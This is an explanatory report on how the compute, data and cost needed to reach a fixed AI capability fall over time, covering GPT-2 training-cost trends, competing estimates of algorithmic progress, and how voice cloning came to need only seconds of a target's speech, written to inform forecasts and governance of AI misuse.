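# How the data, compute and skill needed for AI misuse fall over time

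## What an input requirement is and what makes it fall

The inputs needed to misuse an AI system are computing power, data, money, time and some skill. The amounts needed for any one harmful result tend to fall from year to year, and estimating how long a safeguard will last requires estimating how fast they fall. Training a program to sort photographs is a harmless example of the pattern. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) tracks the lowest cost of training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. That cost fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021. The report gives the fall as a factor of 223, although dividing one price by the other gives about 242. On either figure, the cost halved roughly every six months.

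### Outcome, actor, date and input

An input requirement is the smallest amount of an input that a given actor needs to reach a given outcome at a given date. It can be written as a function, R(outcome, actor, date, input). In the ImageNet figures, the outcome is 93% accuracy, the actor is a skilled team working on a public benchmark, the date is 2017 or 2021, and the input is dollars spent on training. Claims about misuse seldom include all four.

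Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, pointed to a system that could make a deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, from as few as 32 video frames. They argued that a technique needing thousands of hours of footage would do far less damage. Shortening this to "a deepfake takes 32 frames" leaves out too much. The short version doesn't specify whether the video has to fool a friend on a small screen or a forensic analyst, or whether it was made by the researchers who built the system or a teenager who has never written a program. It has no date, so the figure can't go into a trend. It also gives the amount of data about the victim but not the hours of computing. With so much unspecified, a sceptic who tried it and got a poor result would not have refuted the claim.

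The outcome needs the most care, because a small change in its wording can reverse the trend. A requirement can only be tracked against an outcome that stays fixed over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with chess. The hardware needed to beat the human world champion has fallen from an IBM supercomputer to any budget smartphone, but the hardware needed to beat the best rival chess program has no reason to fall, because the rival improves too.

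### Training, weights and inference

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". AI also requires people with the skill to combine them.

Training uses all of these inputs. A developer feeds examples to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and software adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a finished model is in practice a large file of them. The first and longest stage, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. For a leading model, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning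 is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Inference is running the trained model each time somebody asks it for something.

The unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, and inference compute is the number used to run the model. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a little over three years to complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP. A thousand such chips would need a little over a day if they never stood idle.

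Misuse depends greatly on who holds a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets users send requests, which it can log, refuse or charge for. If the developer instead publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify them, and no one can recall the copies.

### How one input replaces another

The inputs to a result are partly interchangeable. In a hypothetical case, a developer can reach the same result with more data and less computing, or with less data and more computing. Each training example costs $30 to collect.

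| Method | GPU-hours | Examples | Total cost at $5 per GPU-hour | Total cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly data | 100 | 100 | $3,500 | $3,200 |
| Mostly compute | 1,000 | 10 | $5,300 | $2,300 |

When computing is expensive, the developer collects a hundred examples. Once the price drops to $2 per GPU-hour, using ten examples and a long computation is cheaper. An observer who tracked only the examples would report a tenfold fall in the data requirement and might credit a new algorithm, when only the price of a GPU-hour had changed. The table also shows the effect of controlling a single input. A rule that denied this developer the thousand GPU-hours would add $900 to the bill but leave the result within reach. A figure for one input therefore means little without the amounts of the others.

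Real systems allow such trades. For most of the past decade, developers got better models by spending more on training. More recently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they have also gained a lot by using more inference compute, letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Fogelson and colleagues note that performance usually climbs over a wide range of inference compute and then flattens.

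### Shared cost and marginal requirement

A misuser can also use work that somebody else has already done instead of doing it himself. The shared requirement is what it takes to train, once, a model that many people can use. The marginal requirement is what one more user needs for one more target, given the models already available. If F is the shared requirement and m the marginal one, n targets require F + nm in total, but someone who starts from a finished model needs only nm.

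Tucker and colleagues put the same idea in terms of data. They write f(d) for the performance a system reaches with d examples of the task. Transfer learning, in which a model first trains on other data, has the same effect as adding c examples, so performance becomes f(d + c). Each example in that other data can be less useful than an example of the task. Suppose a result takes 10,000 examples from scratch, and the developer of a base model has already trained it on a million general examples that are worth 9,900 of them. The user now has to find only 100. The system has used about a hundred times as much data in total, but the user supplies a hundredth as much. Imitating a victim can therefore get easier even as AI systems train on more data.

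The gap in money is just as wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, cost about $10,000. That figure leaves out pre-training, so it measures the cost of the last step for someone who already has the base model.

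Controls usually apply to only one of these costs. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest input to govern because chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and very few firms make them. They contrast this with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. But large clusters of chips matter most for the shared cost. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to very large training runs, do little to restrain a person who downloads the finished weights.

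### What drives the fall

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost of training to cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. For misuse, the release of finished models also lowers the input requirement, and the paper treats this separately.

On hardware, they cite a finding that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined NVIDIA's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s through 2025 and found that performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, grew about 41% a year, which is again a doubling every two years. Launch prices rose about 15% a year, so the savings go to those who can rent a chip by the hour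 or keep it busy. Memory per dollar grew only about 9% a year, doubling in eight years. Someone limited by fitting a large model into memory should therefore expect less help from hardware improvements than someone limited by the number of operations.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, algorithms would have cut the price by a factor of about 40 from 2017 to 2021, while hardware whose price performance doubles every two years would have cut it by a factor of 4. Together these give a rough estimate of 160, compared with the observed 242, which suggests that most of the fall came from software. Chips specialised for low-precision arithmetic could account for the difference, since the same account says they raised price performance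 by up to a further factor of ten. The yearly rate of algorithmic improvement is much less certain for language models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

The release of finished models lowers requirements suddenly, while the other two causes lower them gradually. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else's training requirement for that level of ability falls to zero. They still need the hardware to run the model, any fine-tuning their purpose demands, and the skill to do both. Abilities also spread from closed models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading systems. Because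 distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it cannot create new abilities by itself.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps everyone, including the companies that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this, adapting the one that Tucker and colleagues had made for data. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b through hardware price performance, b = f_h(i). The budget buys performance p through algorithmic efficiency, p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives compute efficiency:

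p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, which shifts the curve relating dollars to performance. This has two effects. The access effect is the fall in the input requirement: a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given investment buys, and it applies to hobbyists and the richest laboratories alike.

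In an invented example that shows how the effects combine, a dangerous capability X costs $1 billion to train today, and that cost falls tenfold every two years. A company that spends $100 million per model reaches X after two years, a smaller firm with $1 million after six, and an individual with $10,000 after ten. By the time the smaller firm reaches X, the large company can use its unchanged budget for training that would have cost $100 billion at the start, which may give it a further capability Y that nobody else has.

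Large investors tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first because, if a capability appears once performance passes some threshold, actors cross that threshold in the order of their budgets. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* uses the term "critical period" for the interval before many poorer groups can follow. During this period, a government can learn from the leading developers what is coming and prepare defences, possibly with the help of those developers' stronger models.

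In this model, if training costs fall by a factor g each year, an actor with budget i₂ reaches a capability log(i₁/i₂) / log(g) years after an actor with a larger budget i₁. This lag doesn't depend on the capability's original cost, so a more expensive capability arrives later for both actors but with the same gap between them. The lag does depend strongly on g. For a hundredfold difference in budgets, it is a little over four years if costs fall threefold a year and a little over one year if they fall sixtyfold.

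### Where the model stops

The model assumes that every actor's investment stays constant, that efficiency gains reach all actors equally, and that each actor can use only models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues state these assumptions and then relax them.

Investment has grown fast, mostly among the leading developers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Rising budgets let the leaders reach a new capability sooner, which widens their lead but does not delay small actors. When small actors reach that capability depends on their own budgets and on how fast costs fall.

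The assumption that everyone has equal access to the gains is more doubtful. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, and several large companies design their own chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains stays inside the firms that make them, which would slow diffusion. Even published methods may favour large users. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual innovations in small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Even after adding gains reported in the literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold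 improvement at small scale. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The experiments used very small models, so the figures for large scales are extrapolations. If the finding is right, the compute needed to train a model from scratch on a small budget has fallen much more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Many published rates cannot be used to test this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that progress is the same at every scale because the data are too thin to check.

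The assumption that actors use only their own models is especially unrealistic for misuse. People can query a closed model or download an open one, and a capable state or criminal group can steal the weights. Each of these routes lets a poor actor use a capability before it could afford to train a model that has it. The date when it could afford the training is therefore better read as the latest date by which it could use the capability.

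Pilz and colleagues add that data can run short and that compute without skilled engineers does not guarantee a good model. They also name an exception to the rule that the largest investors reach new capabilities first. Some specialised models are dangerous at modest scale. The protein predictor AlphaFold, a possible forerunner of tools that could assist weapons work, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Anyone watching only the biggest training runs would miss such a model.

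Whether the leaders' advantage lasts depends on how performance grows with compute. Pilz and colleagues observed that the advantage shrinks wherever performance has a ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues have since worked out the exact condition. They assume that the leader's effective compute grows by a larger factor each year than the small developer's, indefinitely. If the measure of performance has an upper bound, such as 100% on a test, the gap between the two eventually closes. If it has no bound, then, under a mild condition on the shape of the curve, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The gap can take a long time to close, and it may widen first.

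Many misuse outcomes are bounded. Once a model can guide a novice through a key step or automate a phishing campaign, further improvement may add little to the harm. Small developers can eventually build models capable of these outcomes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that other quantities have no ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can handle, or depend on an opponent, such as the ability to adapt to an active defender. In those cases a leader's advantage can persist, and the leader may be a defender. Tucker and colleagues had already warned that lower requirements apply to defenders as well as attackers, so a measured fall in a requirement shows how many people could attempt a harm but not how many would succeed.

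## Training compute for a language model of fixed ability

The best-documented fall in what it takes to train a language model of fixed ability is for GPT-2, a program that continues any passage of text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has since tried to train a model of the same ability as cheaply as possible, and his published runs show the price of roughly the same result at several dates.

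### The price of GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 units, specialised processors that Google rents out. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, puts the cost at about $43,000, based on the 2019 price of $8 per unit per hour. In 2024 he reproduced the model in a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). His later program, nanochat, needed about 12 hours on the same kind of machine in October 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 3.04 hours in January 2026. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists a record of 1.65 hours by 14 March 2026.

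| Date | Hours | Price per hour | Cost of the run | Fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 | $256 | $43,000 | – |
| 2024 | 24 | $28 | $672 | 64-fold |
| October 2025 | 12 | $24 | $288 | 149-fold |
| January 2026 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | 589-fold |
| March 2026 | 1.65 | $24 (assumed) | $40 | 1,086-fold |

The cost of the same ability fell 589-fold over the seven years to January 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Including the March record raises the yearly rate to about 2.7-fold. The cost fell about 2.3-fold a year up to 2024, then more than fourfold a year between the 2024 run and January 2026. Some of that speedup probably reflects the number of people who had started competing for the record.

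The ability reached in this series is not strictly fixed. The 2024 run matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, while nanochat has to beat GPT-2's average over 22 benchmarks. A contributor can also cut training time by finding training text that suits the test. In early March 2026 a change of dataset cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and nobody has shown that the resulting model equals GPT-2 at everything GPT-2 could do. Each price covers one successful run and leaves out the experiments before it.

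Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), broke down the fall in the cost of training GPT-2 between 2019 and 2024 by cause. A TPU v3 unit delivered at most 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 delivers up to 1,979 trillion for $3.44, so a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations on the H100. Karpathy's run also needed only about a third as many operations, because it used better-filtered text and made fewer passes over it. Those two factors would reduce the upper estimate of the original cost from $50,000 to about $1,700. Gundlach attributes the remaining drop to $672, a factor of about 2.5, to software that keeps the chips busier. These figures are rough, because OpenAI never published how many passes over the text GPT-2 made, and Gundlach thinks the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

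The hardware share is probably too large as well. The H100 figure is a peak rate that assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, and the chip's ordinary 16-bit rate is about half that. Using the ordinary rate reduces the hardware gain to a factor of 5.5 over five years, very close to the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's datacenter chips. Dividing the yearly factor of 2.5 by 1.41 leaves a factor of about 1.8 a year for better algorithms, data and software combined.

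### Estimates that pool many models

GPT-2 is one small model, and forecasters want a rate that also holds for larger ones. They have most often quoted the rate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues summarise its finding as a halving, every eight months, of the compute needed for a given performance. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.83 a year, usually rounded to three.

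The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, which researchers usually judge by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. An estimate based on loss therefore misses the gains from that stage, and because those gains have been large since 2024, the threefold figure now describes a past period.

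In December 2025 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaced loss with test scores. No single test works for long, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The researchers took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale on which every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty. They then related capability to training compute F:

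C = k log F + b

k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability C falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. This was possible for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

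Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Estimating k from the LLaMA 2 models alone gives a factor of four a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A separate calculation that follows the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, gives about nine. The sixfold figure draws on a large collection of scores, but k, the number it is most sensitive to, comes from only twelve models.

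The highest of the well-known estimates does not use k. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and covers models from 2023 to 2025. The paper picks a score on a composite index of ten benchmarks, finds the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draws a line through those models. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Repeating this for thirteen scores produced a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

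This comes closest to what a forecaster of misuse wants to know, the least compute that has sufficed at each date, but each trend line is based on only a few models. One of the scores gave a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. The first model in the data to reach that score, xAI's Grok 3, took an enormous amount of compute, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less. The fall was so steep because the line started with an inefficient model, since algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Even without that score, the older threefold estimate looks too low, because most of the other scores also gave falls of more than tenfold a year.

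A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar rate without any line-fitting. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to about a 40-fold fall in training compute per year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and uses more compute to run on the same questions, which offsets some of the saving in training.

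### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All these estimates describe progress as a single multiplier that applies to everyone. The main challenge to this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest improvements help mostly in large training runs. They replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

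Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A·C^(−α) with the old method and as B·C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute that the new method needs gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents α and β are equal, and keeps growing with compute if β is larger. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one change to a model's design saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

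Gundlach and colleagues trained models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Changes that researchers had made to the transformer after 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. Replacing the LSTM, the usual design for language models before the transformer, with the transformer gave a larger gain as compute grew. The other change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Their earlier rule of thumb led them to use too many parameters and too little text, and the waste increased with the amount of compute.

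At 2023 training budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated efficiency gains are 352-fold from the switch to the transformer, 3.7-fold from better division of compute, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. The total gain is around 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year, compared with the older estimate of 2.83-fold per year. The first two gains depend on the size of the training run, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add up. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same years could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in a decade.

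These totals are uncertain. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues gave for a 2026 conference put the total at 6,930, twice the figure in the latest version of the paper. Their LSTMs had also been tuned less than transformers, which could exaggerate the difference. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the benchmark study, reviewed the dispute for Epoch AI in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho objects that the experiments stop below 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further. The evidence for slow progress in small models is much firmer than the evidence for fast progress in large ones, because the experiments directly measured progress only in small models.

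One of the more recent direct measurements, by Gundlach, uses a public contest in which programmers race to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss, on the same text and the same eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the starting code took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024, and that contributors had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By 2026 the total gain was about 30-fold, nearly all of it from using fewer operations. Because the starting code represents the methods of 2019, Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years and gets 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size.

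The estimated yearly rate depends as much on the choice of seven years as on the data. The same 30-fold gain would be more than fivefold a year if spread over the two years of the contest, and the time fell 15-fold in the first year alone. The longer period is better for estimating how fast researchers find improvements, but a person who copies the winning code gets the whole gain at once.

The contest also holds the training text constant, so its results leave out gains from better text. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* described an experiment that combined model recipes with public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency about 15-fold over six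 years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the product of the separate gains. The experiment measured ability by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and the newer collections may have helped simply because they contain more text that resembles those tests. Gundlach estimates that efficiency rises about 2.2-fold a year when better data and better use of it are included, but that estimate relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

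Four rough estimates of the yearly fall in compute for small models are therefore close: a factor of 1.6 from the contest, 1.57 from the experiment with dated text, 1.8 from Karpathy's costs after removing the effect of hardware, and 2.2 with a generous allowance for data. They are not fully independent, because they share some code and text. Still, a threefold yearly fall looks too fast for someone who trains a small model from scratch.

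### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up efficiency is the yearly factor by which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much more the leading developers can get from their compute because of better methods, and measuring it requires estimating how well an old method would have performed with a compute budget it was never run with. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, and the experiments with LSTMs and transformers compare methods directly.

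Only some of the estimates include distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, because their training compute doesn't count what was spent on the stronger model. The MIRI estimate includes them. Including them makes sense for misuse, since a person copying an existing capability doesn't have to train the original model. Including them would be wrong for predicting when someone could reach a capability that no available model has yet.

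Estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Loss-based figures cover only pre-training. Benchmark scores reflect the gains from later training, but the compute estimates behind the MIRI figure generally leave out the compute used for it. The author expects that compute to be under a tenth of the pre-training compute for most of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, the omission will make new models appear to need less training compute than they do.

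Benchmarks also overstate progress if developers tune their models to them. A newer model may have been trained on a test's questions, or on thousands much like them, while an older model was not. The Epoch AI review treats the fastest estimates as slightly less certain for this reason. The reduction is small because newer models also do better on work that no benchmark covers. A forecaster tracking one harmful outcome can address this bias by testing old and new models on that outcome.

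Even with perfect data, the measured growth in efficiency would depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same efficient variant of the transformer. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so growth measured that way is zero. The 63% growth does not reduce the compute needed by a developer who already uses the best public method.

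Agreement between estimates can mislead in the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published figures, which all imply a halving every six to eight months, describe different processes. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running a model.

Given these problems, the Epoch AI review's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. The review also explains why that rate is hard to believe. It implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, is a million times more efficient, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the difference. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, suggests a fall of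 two- to fivefold a year. Those models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on a discussion forum, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training. If models improve while compute stays within the same limit, much of the improvement must come from better data and training methods rather than from larger runs. Some of those methods may work only in runs of that size, so it is unclear how much they help a small developer.

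A tenfold rate therefore seems reasonable for a well-funded developer that can use other people's models and data, provided the forecaster keeps the wide interval. Applying it to a hobbyist who starts from nothing would contradict the direct measurements.

### From compute to money

The cost of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number a dollar buys. If better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of a each year and hardware raises the operations per dollar by a factor of h, the cost falls by a factor of a × h each year. The table below shows how long the cost of a run would take to fall from $10 million to $10,000, using h = 1.41 from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

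| Source of the compute estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $10 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models, fixed data | 1.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI review, best guess | 10 | 14 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 23 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 85 | 1.6 |

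The waiting times vary less than the rates do. Raising the rate from 10-fold to 60-fold a year brings the date forward by only one year, while lowering it to 1.6-fold delays the date by almost six. The forecast therefore depends most on whether the low estimates apply to the actor in question.

Figures in dollars, such as the cost of GPT-2, already include the hardware gain, so multiplying them by h would count it twice. The calculation also assumes that the actor can rent chips at market prices and keep them busy. A person with an old graphics card benefits from better algorithms, but not from cheaper new hardware until they replace the card.

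### Who faces which rate

The slow rates of decline apply to a misuser who trains a model from scratch on a small budget. At $3 per H100-hour, $10,000 buys about 3,300 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP if the chip runs at 40% of an ordinary peak of 10^15 operations a second. This is hundreds of times more compute than the largest of the small-scale experiments used and many thousands of times less than a frontier run uses. At this scale, the compute needed probably falls between 1.6-fold and threefold a year, which means the cost falls roughly two- to fourfold a year.

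Few misusers have reason to start from scratch. Those who train on text written by stronger models, or copy a published recipe and dataset, benefit from catch-up efficiency, so the estimates of ten- to twentyfold a year are more relevant to them. The same rates apply to companies and states that want to match an existing model without access to its weights, but not to a specialised model for which no good public data or stronger teacher model exists.

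The training price matters little to a misuser who can download a finished model. In November 2019, when training GPT-2 still cost about $43,000, anyone could download the full version. Such a person only has to wait until some developer publishes weights with the ability in question. Catch-up efficiency indirectly affects when that happens, because cheaper training lets more organisations build such a model, and only one of them has to publish it.

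Someone who downloads a model still has to pay to run it, and that cost follows a separate trend. An estimate quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the efficiency gain for open models at about threefold a year, excluding the fall in hardware prices. The essay attributes most of this gain to developers copying the abilities of large models into small ones. Smaller models also need less memory, which helps people with ordinary computers more than faster chips do, because memory per dollar has grown slowly.

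## Voice cloning: how much of a person's speech is needed

A voice clone is speech that a computer generates in the voice of a chosen speaker, usually from typed text. Making one requires a trained model and recordings of that speaker talking. In late 2017, a convincing artificial voice required about a day of studio recordings. Developers now advertise cloning from three seconds of recorded speech.

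### The published figures since 2017

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) trained Google's Tacotron 2 on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker, and the system could speak only in her voice. Two months later, *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cloned voices from one to ten short clips. It put the usual requirement at about 20 hours of speech for a single-voice system, or 20 minutes per person for a model that learned 108 voices together. In June 2018, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used about five seconds. Microsoft's VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used three seconds, as does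 the open-weight system that Alibaba's Qwen team released with the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | System | Speech from the target | Speech from other people | Hardware reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Tacotron 2 | 24.6 hours | none | 1 GPU, then 32, for training |
| February 2018 | Arık and colleagues | 1 to 10 clips of a few seconds | 820 hours, 2,484 speakers | – |
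| June 2018 | Jia and colleagues | about 5 seconds | 436 hours, plus roughly 39,000 hours without transcripts | – |
| January 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours, about 7,000 speakers | 16 GPUs for training |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | over 5 million hours | one device for running it |

Voice cloning came to need less speech from the target (the marginal requirement) because developers trained systems on more speech from other people (the shared requirement). How fast the shared data grew depends on which speech is counted. Wang and colleagues compare their 60,000 hours with at most 600 for earlier systems, a hundredfold rise, but this counts only the speech used to train a system to talk. Jia and colleagues also used 36 million voice-search clips, with a median length of 3.9 seconds, to train a separate network to tell speakers apart. Those clips total roughly 39,000 hours,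 so if all speech is counted, the rise from 2018 to 2023 was only about 1.5-fold.

Running these systems takes little hardware. Qwen3-TTS comes in sizes of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small compared with leading language models, and takes about three seconds of computing to produce ten seconds of speech. *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026) describes a Turkish speech model with only 7.6 million parameters that generates speech 41 times faster than real time on two threads of a laptop processor. This suggests that generating speech can take little computing, but cloning an arbitrary voice may take a larger model.

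### How other people's recordings replace the target's

Most of what a speech system has to learn is common to all speakers of a language, such as which sounds the letters stand for and where a sentence pauses. Arık and colleagues separate this common part from the individual part. Their system generates

speech = f(text, e; W)

where W is a set of about 25 million weights that all voices share, and e is an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes one voice. A single-speaker system has to learn everything from one person's recordings. A cloning system arrives with W already trained, so the new recordings only have to determine e, which in one version was 512 numbers.

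One way to find e is to adjust it by trial and error until the system reproduces the target's clips, which took about eight hours per voice. The other is to train a second network, a speaker encoder, that computes e directly from the audio in a few seconds. Arık and colleagues also tried adjusting all 25 million weights to the new voice, which took up to five minutes and gave the best results when they had more than five clips.

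Jia and colleagues trained their speaker encoder on recordings labelled only with who was talking. Training moved the embeddings of two clips closer together if they came from the same person and further apart if they didn't. The encoder therefore had to capture what distinguishes one voice from another, such as pitch and resonance, and ignore the words. A clip of a new speaker places that person among thousands of known voices, and the system uses similar voices to infer how the person pronounces sounds that the clip doesn't contain. Some of these inferences were wrong, and the clones sometimes had a different accent from the person they imitated.

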